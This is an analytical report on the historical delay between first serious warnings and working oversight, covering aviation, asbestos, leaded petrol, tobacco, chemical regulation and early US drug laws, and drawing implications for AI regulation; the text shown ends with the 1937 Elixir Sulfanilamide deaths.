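# How long past technology oversight took to build after the first serious warning, and what this implies for AI

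## How the delay is measured and what stages it has

In technology oversight, a body that can refuse a licence, levy a fine or close a plant checks real products and sites against safety rules. Boilers, medicines, factories, nuclear reactors and aircraft all come under it today, but few did at the start. In most cases, someone who knew the technology had publicly described a specific harm years or decades before the first inspector started work. The length of that delay now matters for artificial intelligence (AI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. If past delays had a usual length, or some kinds of early work reliably shortened them, the record would help in judging how soon AI oversight could start to work.

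Technology changes faster than laws and institutions adapt, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give several reasons for it. Developers know more than the officials who govern them, companies can outbid governments for skilled staff, and interest groups lobby to keep arrangements they profit from. Another reason is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) states that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens because an early technology is still changing, and its effects show only after people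 have built it, deployed it and scaled it up.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that law need not keep pace with technology, because general, time-tested rules rarely need changing for a new technology and premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experiment. A long delay is therefore not proof of failure by itself. It still needs measuring, and the result depends a good deal on which events are chosen as its start and end.

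### Where the clock starts and stops

The delay is the time between the first serious warning and working oversight. The first serious warning is the earliest public statement of a specific harm, with evidence, by someone competent to judge it. Private memos and general unease about machines do not count. Working oversight means a body with legal or binding powers, usable standards or tests, and staff who apply them to real products or sites.

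*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* instead counts from the announcement of a new AI capability to the moment regulators acknowledge it or pass a law aimed at it. A capability is easier to date than a warning, but starting there holds the authorities responsible for years in which nobody had shown any harm. Stopping at the law can understate the delay, because the rules may still have to be written. Several driverless cars finished the American military's desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first state law on such cars six years later, in 2011, but that law mostly told the motor vehicle department to write rules.

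The U.S. Air Commerce Act of 1926 shows why passing a law does not end the delay. The Act took effect on 20 May 1926, the day President Calvin Coolidge signed it, and made it unlawful to fly an unregistered aircraft in interstate commerce. But the Department of Commerce had not yet written the registration rules, and the Act barred penalties for violations in the first 90 days. So a pilot who crossed a state line that June flew under much the same conditions as in April.

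### The four stages

The recognition stage starts with the first serious warning, a claim supported by evidence. It ends when the responsible authorities officially accept that the harm is real, for example in a minister's statement or the finding of an inquiry. The mandate stage then runs until a law, a treaty or a binding condition (such as a term in a licence or grant) gives someone the power to act.

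The set-up stage comes next. It starts once the legal power exists and ends when the agency has written the standards, developed the tests, and hired and trained the staff it needs to use that power. The enforcement stage runs from then until the first inspections, refusals or penalties that change conduct. This stage is easy to overlook because an agency with all its staff and rules in place looks finished, even though it may not yet have caused anyone to change a design or ground a machine.

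This report splits the delay into stages because different people hold up each one. Better evidence may speed up recognition but not help an agency that cannot find engineers. A preparatory step is work done before the law requires it, such as a draft bill, a test method or a voluntary inspectorate. Whether it saves time depends on which stage is slow.

### The arithmetic

Write R, M, S and E for the lengths of the recognition, mandate, set-up and enforcement stages. If each begins only when the one before it has finished, then

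lag = R + M + S + E.

Suppose officials take 6 years to accept a warning, legislators take 4 more to pass a law, the new agency needs 3 to write standards and train staff, and another year goes by before it refuses or fines anyone. The lag is 6 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 14 years. Now let engineers start on the standards as soon as officials accept the harm, while legislators are still arguing. Set-up runs alongside the mandate stage and only the longer of the two counts:

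lag = R + max(M, S) + E.

With the same numbers, the total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 years. The overlap saves the shorter of M and S, which is 3 years in this case.

Overlap therefore saves little time when either stage is short. If the legislature is quick (M = 1) and the technical job is hard (S = 5), the lag is 13 years in sequence and 12 with overlap. Passing the law even faster would not shorten the lag, because the standards would still take 5 years. Starting on the standards 3 years before officials accept the harm would cut the lag to 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 years, because only 2 years of set-up would remain when recognition ends.

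The second formula somewhat overstates the time preparation saves, because some set-up has to wait for a law. Inspectors need a right of entry and agencies need a budget. If 1 of the 3 years of set-up in the first example cannot begin until the law passes, the lag is 6 + max(4, 2) + 1 + 1 = 12 years, and preparation saves 2 years instead of 3. But the formula also treats M as fixed. Legislators may well act sooner when they already have a finished draft, in which case preparation would save more time.

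### American aviation

The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. In September 1908 Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first aeroplane passenger to die in a crash, with Orville Wright at the controls. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 and the Federal Aviation Act in 1958. The 1958 act created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The delay before oversight of American aviation was less than 18 years if measured from Selfridge's death to the 1926 act, and nearly 55 years if measured from the first flight to the 1958 act.

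| Clock starts | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | Grace period under the first rules ends, July 1927 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | 22 years 5 months | 23 years 6 months | 54 years 8 months |
| First passenger death, September 1908 | 17 years 8 months | 18 years 9 months | 49 years 11 months |

The first flight is a poor starting point because it was not a warning. The death in 1908 is better. The definition requires a statement and a crash is an event, but it is the closest match with a firm date. 1958 is far too late as an end point, because federal inspectors had been examining aircraft for three decades by then. The government had also run air traffic control since 1936, when, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, it took over three centres that airlines had opened the year before with its encouragement. The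 later statutes reorganised and extended a system that already worked. The most defensible measure runs from September 1908 to July 1927, just under nineteen years.

Most of that delay was in recognition, at least if official acceptance is dated to July 1921, when Herbert Hoover, the new Secretary of Commerce, called aviation groups to Washington. Johnson (2011), in *Taking Off*, a history of American aviation policy between the wars, quotes Hoover's notes for the meeting, in which he called for federal flying rules, an inspection service and pilot licences to protect the public. That date makes R 12 years and 10 months. The figure overstates how slow officials were to see the danger, because for much of the period there was hardly any civil aviation to regulate. But the danger was known. Johnson notes that of the first forty pilots the Post Office hired to fly the mail, eight were alive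 eight years later.

The aviation industry wanted the rules for commercial reasons. More than fifty executives and pilots petitioned the President for federal leadership in 1921. Johnson quotes a letter from that December in which Hoover told a congressman that no other industry "favors having itself regulated" by Washington. Airlines could not make money if people thought of flying as a stunt show, and manufacturers hoped that airworthiness certificates would weed out bad designs and make the public trust the rest. Executives also feared a patchwork of state laws, and they wanted lighted airways and emergency fields, which no single firm would build because its competitors could use them for free. The FAA (2012) likewise says that industry leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

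Even so, the mandate stage took 4 years and 10 months. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, thinks Hoover's remark was not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby often could not agree on anything. Several bills failed. States' rights advocates disliked federal control, many politicians suspected an "aviation trust" of wartime profiteering, and Hoover handled the drafting of one bill so badly that he alienated influential congressmen. Johnson puts more weight on the lack of public pressure on Congress to act.

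The events that followed are a fair example of what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political support coincide. In February 1925 Congress handed the airmail routes to private carriers under a law with no safety rules, so unlicensed pilots would soon be flying the mail in uninspected planes. That September a Navy airship crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, the best-known champion of air power, accused the administration of criminal neglect. Coolidge, who wanted to head off Mitchell's plan for a single air department, appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. It heard 99 witnesses and reported by the end of the year.

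The solution already existed. The Senate bill that followed resembled earlier bills that had failed, and the House version drew much of its language from William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had worked on aviation law since 1920. Coolidge, with a larger majority in Congress, told its leaders plainly what he wanted. He signed the Act less than eight months after the Morrow board first met.

Set-up was quick. According to the FAA, MacCracken took charge of the new Aeronautics Branch on 11 August 1926. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.* gives the later dates. An inspector tested the first aircraft on 7 December, and MacCracken issued the first regulations on 31 December, about seven months after the Act. Inspection began before the first rules, so the stages can overlap. Pilots, mechanics and owners had to apply for licences by 1 May 1927 or face a $500 fine, and those who applied in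 time could carry on as before until 1 July, so the enforcement stage lasted six months. It probably helped that MacCracken had drafted much of the law he now administered, and that the Act let the department accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers, so it did not need many inspectors at the start.

With these lengths, the first formula gives 12 years 10 months, plus 4 years 10 months, plus 7 months, plus 6 months, or nearly nineteen years in total. If every rule and inspector had been ready on the day Coolidge signed, the country would have gained only seven months, so that kind of preparation could not have mattered much for American aviation. The draft bills may have mattered more, because they were ready when the chance to legislate came, though that is harder to prove.

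The split between the recognition and mandate stages depends on whose acceptance counts. If it is Congress's rather than the Commerce Department's, recognition arguably lasted until the Morrow report in late 1925, and the mandate stage shrinks to about half a year. The total stays the same, so comparisons of single stages across technologies are less reliable than comparisons of whole lags.

### Britain's earlier start

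Britain had a statute to protect the public from aircraft by June 1911, two years after Louis Blériot flew across the Channel. According to Wikipedia's *Aerial Navigation Act 1911*, it did little more than allow the government to close airspace, so it did not end the lag either. Winston Churchill signed the detailed rules, the London Gazette's *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919*, on 30 April 1919, seven years and eight months before MacCracken issued the American ones. Measured from the death in 1908, the lag was under eleven years in Britain and almost nineteen in the United States.

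The British rules were detailed. Before a new type of passenger aircraft could carry passengers, the government had to approve its design and construction and see it pass flying trials. The maker's employees could inspect later aircraft of the same type, under arrangements that officials approved and could test. A licensed person other than the pilot had to examine each passenger aircraft every day it flew. Inspectors had access to the workshops during working hours, and a violation could bring six months in prison or a £200 fine.

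Timing explains part of the difference. The war had suspended civil flying, and the government could set conditions for its return. The RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919* dates the new Department of Civil Aviation to 12 February, the first permitted civil flights to 1 May, and the first daily London–Paris airline service to 25 August. The department was set up eleven weeks before the rules, which came almost four months before the airline service. The United States still had no federal department for civil aviation, only the independent measures that some states and cities had drafted, as Wynn describes in *Regulation, Control, Development*.

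This fits the Collingridge dilemma rather badly. Britain wrote its rules when control was easy, and it knew enough to write them because years of military flying had shown how aircraft fail. The Americans waited longer, but control was still easy when they acted, because their airlines often owned four or five aircraft each and were asking for rules. It is less clear whether starting early harmed British aviation. The popular history Wonders of World Aviation records that many people in 1920 thought the conditions on manufacture and flight too strict, but maintains that they encouraged the right kind of development. The 1919 regulations did leave some room for new designs, since an experimental aircraft on a test flight within three miles of an aerodrome or factory needed no registration.

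## From a first warning to accepted evidence: asbestos, lead and other chemicals

The cause of death is usually clear after an aircraft crash, but a chemical may take forty years to kill. By then the victim may have changed jobs and smoked for decades, so doctors and officials can sincerely disagree about the cause. Recognizing the hazard can therefore take up most of the time between the first warning and oversight. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral that factories can spin and weave, is a good case to start with. Bartrip (1998) notes in *Too little, too late* that historians of workplace disease have given it more attention than any other subject.

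### Asbestos

Commercial asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. The British factory inspectors' report for 1898 listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were injuring workers' lungs. Lucy Deane, one of the first women inspectors, wrote that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, and that the dust did harm wherever a room's air held a lot of it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a European study of missed warnings, reports that the inspectors' reports circulated widely among politicians and officials, who neither disputed these remarks nor acted on them.

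Stronger evidence came in 1906, when Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old asbestos worker with fatal lung disease. The man had said that of the ten people working in his room when he started, only he was still alive. Murray also said he had heard that factories were now doing more to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases, and nobody tried to trace the other nine workers. In the same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British Factory Department looked into asbestos in 1912 and 1917, and both times found too little evidence to do more.

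In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke described the death of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale asbestos worker, in the *British Medical Journal*. Other doctors then published cases, and in March 1928 the department asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, to investigate. About a quarter of the 363 workers he examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66 per cent among those with twenty or more years in the trade and zero among those with under four. His report, written with the engineer Charles Price, came out in March 1930, which is the natural point to end the recognition stage.

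An Act of 1901 already allowed the Home Secretary to declare a trade dangerous and make rules for it, so Parliament did not need to pass a new law. Bartrip describes how inspectors and manufacturers met in July 1930 and set up a joint committee to work out the ventilation. The committee also had to decide how much dust was too much. Because Merewether had found little disease among spinners, it took the dust level in one ordinary kind of spinning as its "dust datum" and required extraction for anything dustier. The trade unions commented on a draft, and the Asbestos Industry Regulations took effect on 1 March 1932. Counted from 1898, recognition took about 32 years, the mandate stage took no time because the legal power already existed, and set-up took two years.

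It is harder to say how well the rules worked. Gee and Greenberg count only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and say the rules covered parts of manufacturing but neglected people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers, who were at greater risk. Bartrip replies that recorded asbestosis deaths in 1957 were only double those of 1931, although imports had grown by more than 600 per cent. That comparison overstates how well the rules worked, because people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust years earlier, when the industry was smaller. Still, Richard Doll, the epidemiologist who studied the Rochdale workers in the 1950s, also concluded that disease had become less common among workers who had spent fewer years in the old conditions.

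The 1931 rules covered only asbestosis. Doctors in Germany, Britain and the United States reported lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s and 1940s, and Germany began to compensate victims in 1943. In 1955 Doll published his finding that Rochdale employees with at least twenty years' exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The British government did not compensate victims of the disease until thirty years later, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

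In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced earlier asbestos exposure in all but two. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted the link by 1964. Yet Britain's new dust limit of 1969 did not take cancer into account, and Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999, two years after France. The European Union also adopted a ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

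So experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence within about four years, but a full British ban took another 35 years. Better science could have saved decades before 1930 but much less time after 1964. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which includes Gee and Greenberg's chapter, likewise suggests that lack of political will delayed action on such hazards more than lack of trusted information did.

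One argument for waiting was that asbestos was useful. It protected buildings from fire and made good brake linings, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued it could save more lives than it endangered. But substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used one of them, mineral wool, since the 1940s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace was hardly neutral, but the figure of 52,600 came from a Dutch ministry.

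### Leaded petrol

Lead had been a known poison for centuries when General Motors engineers found in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five men died after breathing tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, publicly warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities.

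The Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference that May, and the manufacturer suspended sales. In January 1926, a committee of experts reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban as long as there were rules for handling the compound. It also asked for further publicly funded research, because effects might appear only after years of use. Congress did not fund it. For about forty years, most of the research came from scientists paid by the lead and motor industries, above all Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive.

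In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead than was natural. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning. Health was one reason. Another was that car makers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and these needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins them. Herbert Needleman's study linking the lead in children's teeth to lower IQ scores appeared in 1979, after the phase-out had begun. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, the European Union did so in 2000 with some exemptions, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

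Henderson was right to expect harm but could not have known how large it would be. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of a second volume of case studies, reports that lead, asbestos and tobacco all caused more kinds of disease than the first warnings described, and at lower doses. Lead is now considered a cause of heart disease in adults as well as of lost intelligence in children. A first warning may therefore understate the harm that follows, which makes the warning easier for officials to set aside.

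### What held up recognition

Asbestos is the clearest example of how slow diseases delay proof. Lung cancer appears about 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. If a factory reduces its dust in 1932, the first cancers among people who have worked only in the cleaner air will appear in the 1950s. By then the factory has probably improved its ventilation again, and the owner can say that the figures reflect past conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They find the argument in Murray's evidence of 1906 and again at a New York conference in 1964, where a study of the Rochdale factory suggested that its hazards might have disappeared completely. Nobody could refute such a claim when it was made, because the only evidence that could do so would not appear for decades.

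Missing records made this worse. Deane wrote in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive, and that only mortality statistics could show what had happened to the rest, but an inspector had no time to collect them. Merewether examined only current employees, so he missed anyone who had left because of illness, and his figure of a quarter was probably too low. In the 1960s Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, asked an asbestos manufacturer for its records, but it refused. He instead used trade union lists of insulation workers, which had been kept for another purpose. Of the 392 he examined with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. In London, Newhouse and Thompson also relied on records not made for their research, the pathology records that one hospital had kept since 1917.

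Even with good records, regulators usually had to prove harm before they could restrict anything. The American committee of 1926 found no proof that leaded petrol was dangerous, and sales resumed, although the committee had not found it safe in the long run. Insurers had a reason to act sooner, because they lose money if they wait too long. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that the work was injurious, only a year after the British Factory Department had found insufficient evidence. Both groups could read much the same medical reports, but an insurer that refused cover unnecessarily lost one customer, while the department would have had to fight an industry over an unnecessary rule.

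Companies can also fund efforts to cast doubt on evidence, as tobacco companies did. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s. In response, American cigarette makers founded their own research committee in 1954, and for decades they said the question was still open. The Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964. Congress required warning labels from 1966 but gave no agency general power over cigarettes until 2009. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "deny and delay" playbook that industries reused over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with recent demands for more evidence before governments regulate AI. They also caution that the people making such demands are diverse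 and do not always agree, and the similarity alone does not show that the demands are wrong.

Industry-funded efforts to cast doubt on the evidence explain less of the asbestos delay than one might expect. In the 1950s the directors of Turner Brothers, which ran the Rochdale factory, tried to suppress Doll's findings after asking him to do the study. But Bartrip finds that the same company shared its ventilation designs with the inspectors in 1930, and neither history describes an organised campaign before then. For the first thirty years officials had little evidence for industry to dispute, mainly because nobody had looked for it.

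### Who has to produce the data

Governments have since tried two ways of dealing with untested chemicals. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. The EPA could order a company to test one of them only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large amounts of it and many people were exposed to it, so the agency often needed data on a chemical before it could require tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

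Asbestos was among the five. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have banned nearly all asbestos products. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. This was 31 years after the mesothelioma paper, and if the EPA could not use the Act to ban asbestos, it was unlikely to succeed with chemicals that were less well understood. It banned no other existing chemical under that part of the Act until Congress rewrote it in 2016.

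The amended Act dropped the least-burdensome test and made it easier for the EPA to order chemical testing. It also required the agency to evaluate existing chemicals and to have at least twenty high-priority evaluations under way by the end of 2019. The EPA restricted five long-lasting chemicals in January 2021. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of asbestos, some with long phase-outs, and by the end of that year it had finished rules on four industrial solvents.

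The European Union put the duty on the seller. Its REACH regulation, adopted in December 2006, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, with data on its properties and hazards, or stop selling it. Existing chemicals got no exemption, only later deadlines, which depended mainly on the yearly tonnage per company:

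| Registration deadline | Existing substances due |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, and smaller amounts of the most hazardous |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes |

By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 substances. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) put the number of chemicals in commercial use at 100,000, so registration covers perhaps a fifth of them. Substances sold in smaller amounts fall below the threshold, and polymers are exempt. A registered substance may still be poorly studied. The law requires less data at lower tonnages, and at first it required officials to check only 5 per cent of the files, a share the Commission raised to 20 per cent in 2020.

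REACH has produced restrictions more slowly than data. By late 2025 about 250 entries were on the EU's list of substances of very high concern. Sellers must tell customers about these substances, but listing alone does not ban them. By 2022 the EU had put 59 substances on a list of those that companies may not use without permission. A separate list of restrictions and bans has more than 70 entries, but many of them, including asbestos, came from older laws. In January 2023 five European governments proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals found in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. The scientific committees did not expect to finish assessing the proposal before 2026. REACH seems to have dealt with the shortage of evidence much better than the American Act did, but it has done less to shorten the time between evidence and a decision.

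A rule requiring tests before sale might have caught asbestos. Experiments on rats around 1911 gave what Merewether later called reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the rule would have forced someone to follow them up. But animal tests can mislead. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, gave rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label on products that contained it. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused these cancers does not operate in people.

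### Whether hindsight chose the cases

The saccharin example points to a difficulty in measuring these delays, because much of the evidence on slow recognition comes from two European Environment Agency volumes that began with hazards that had already proved real, or that the editors thought might. For the fourteen case studies of 2001, the agency asked experts on each hazard to identify the dates of the early warnings, describe how people used them, and work out the costs. For the 2013 volume, the editors took advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational health scientists that Selikoff had helped to found. The agency gave the authors seven set questions and had outside experts review the chapters. It also chose people who had worked on the subject, sometimes for most of their careers. Gee, for example, had visited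 British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union safety adviser.

Someone who knows that a substance proved harmful can usually find an early warning in old reports, and Bartrip thinks this happened with asbestos. Deane's remarks were a few lines in a very long report on many dangers. An 891-page book on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned asbestos once, in a list, and in 1929 a chest specialist could find nothing about it in the standard works on lung disease. The whole British asbestos industry employed 3,762 people in 1921. According to Bartrip, nobody involved at the time complained of delay, and Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector who had moved to the Trades Union Congress, praised the department for its speed. On this view, the lag to March 1932 should be measured from Cooke's paper in 1924, which makes it under eight years instead of about 33.

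Bartrip is right that 1898 is a weak starting date. Deane's statement just about meets the definition of a first serious warning, since it was public, specific, and based on microscopic examination and some medical reports. But no official at the time could have known that it mattered more than the warnings around it. The year 1906 is easier to defend. By then a doctor had given evidence to a government inquiry, a French inspector had reported dozens of deaths, and the Rochdale factory had been making asbestos goods for 26 years, long enough for a survey like Merewether's, which took two years, to find diseased workers. Starting in 1906 gives a lag of about 26 years, and much of it looks avoidable even without hindsight. Legge himself admitted, in a book published in 1934 after his death, that "opportunities for discovery and prevention of asbestos disease were badly missed", though he added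 that he was looking back with present knowledge.

A list of true warnings cannot show how many equally serious warnings were false, and moving one date does not solve this larger problem. The first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each against reviews by international bodies or national agencies or, failing those, against journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the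 risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the saccharin label, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, the planting of extra maize in 1971 because of a crop disease that did less damage than feared, and the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They admit that their sorting of cases was partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently.

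The result is reassuring about regulation but is weaker evidence about how far to trust a warning. Without the 32 open cases, 4 of 56 were false alarms, or 7 per cent, but the study excludes warnings that officials rightly ignored. One was the 1998 claim in *The Lancet* that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. It looked like a serious warning at the time because it came from doctors with data on twelve children, but large studies later found no link. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the share of false alarms rises to 15 of 56, or 27 per cent. That share is too high, because one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. The 32 open cases could move the figure a long way in either direction, and the 88 cases were not a random sample, because they came from lists that critics of regulation had compiled.

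The European Environment Agency also argues that the two kinds of mistake differ in how much harm they do. A government can cancel a needless rule, but it cannot undo a cancer or bring back a species. Swine flu is a partial exception. In early 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. At a meeting that March, one government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. Others thought that distribution would then take too long, and they might well have been right if the flu had returned. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease, including some deaths. The epidemic never came, so storing the vaccine would have cost some money but injured nobody.

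## From accepted evidence to a law: medicines

Officials who dealt with medicines, unlike the British officials who regulated asbestos factories, usually had to persuade a legislature to give them legal power before they could act. The United States passed four main drug laws between 1902 and 1962, three of them less than a year after a disaster. Many people have concluded that deaths produce drug laws. Another explanation, more important to anyone who wants to prepare, is that a disaster leads to a law quickly when someone has already drafted a bill. The laws of 1902 and 1938 help compare these explanations, because nobody had a bill ready when the 1901 disaster happened, while Congress had been arguing over one for more than four years before the 1937 disaster.

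### The first law, 1902

In the 1890s doctors began to treat diphtheria with serum from horses injected with the toxin. In the autumn of 1901 a horse called Jim, which supplied serum to St Louis, caught tetanus. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod 2002) reports that two officials released some of the contaminated serum, and thirteen children died. US Deadly Events' *Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin* dates the deaths to between 19 October and 7 November. Soon afterwards nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

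Doctors had already called for standards for such products, but according to Junod nobody had acted. The medical society of the District of Columbia now proposed a law, and the District's commissioners took the bill through the two committees of Congress that handled the capital's affairs. Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, about eight months after the St Louis deaths. The Act drew little attention. It required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to hold a federal licence. It probably helped that the industry was young and small, and that city and state laboratories had made the first standardised serums.

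### The weak law of 1906

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered other medicines, and no comparable drug disaster preceded it. Congress had been considering food and drug bills since 1879, and historians still disagree about who got the 1906 Act passed. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) examines three explanations: that the Act served the public, that it served the industries it regulated, and that federal officials manipulated information to get it passed.

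The Act banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but not dangerous ones. A company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the medicine matched its stated strength and the label contained nothing false. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover claims to cure a disease. Congress amended the Act the next year to cover them, but officials had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* gives the fullest account of what followed. Cavers, a law professor, advised on the first draft of the replacement law and called himself a biased judge. He describes a horse liniment whose makers relabelled it as a cure for tuberculosis. The government needed ten years and $75,000 to have the claim removed from the label.

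Advertising fell outside the Act. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, describes how the owner of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt, lost in court at least thirteen times and then moved his claims from the label to the radio. She also thinks that respect for Harvey Wiley, the government chemist known as the father of the 1906 Act, kept people from admitting its faults until he died in 1930. If so, the weak law delayed the stronger one, because politicians could say they had already solved the problem.

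### Five years in Congress

Early in 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained the faults of the 1906 Act to Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, and got permission to draft a new one. The recognition stage for medicines in general had therefore ended by then at the latest. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933. Congress took its final vote on 13 June 1938, five years and a day later.

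Cavers gives several reasons for the delay. The industries involved sold about ten billion dollars' worth of goods a year and had businesses in every congressional district. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising revenue and mostly ignored or attacked the bill. President Roosevelt supported it but put other laws first. The drafters were also hurrying to introduce it before the session closed, so they had no text to show the drug and food trades when they called them in for their opinions in April 1933. Cavers came to think that they should have finished the text, sent it round and waited until January, and that industry would still have opposed the bill, but with less suspicion.

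Most of the fighting was over three issues. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once, and in April 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict such seizures. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep its control over advertising, and its heavy lobbying led the House to reject a compromise by 190 to 70 in June 1936, which killed the bill for that Congress. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's scientists on how much residue was safe.

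None of these disputes was about testing new drugs, because no version of the bill before the autumn of 1937 required companies to show the government that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters left this requirement out on purpose. Their task was to improve the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product had reached the shops. Cavers doubted that Congress would have accepted a licensing system, or that the science was ready for one. The draft the government finished in 1933 therefore lacked the section people now remember the law for.

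### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections, and doctors gave it as tablets or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid used as an antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and began shipping it in early September. Nobody tested the mixture on an animal or looked up the solvent, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol damaged the kidneys.

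On 11 October doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association (AMA) about several deaths. The association's laboratory identified the poison and put out a warning. The FDA heard three days later from a New York doctor and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through sales slips, traced travelling salesmen and found one bottle on a patient's grave. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The rest killed 107 people by Junod's count. Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, gives 105, including 34 children.

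Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an elixir. An elixir contains alcohol and this product had none, so the label was false. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it. The court fined the company about $26,000.

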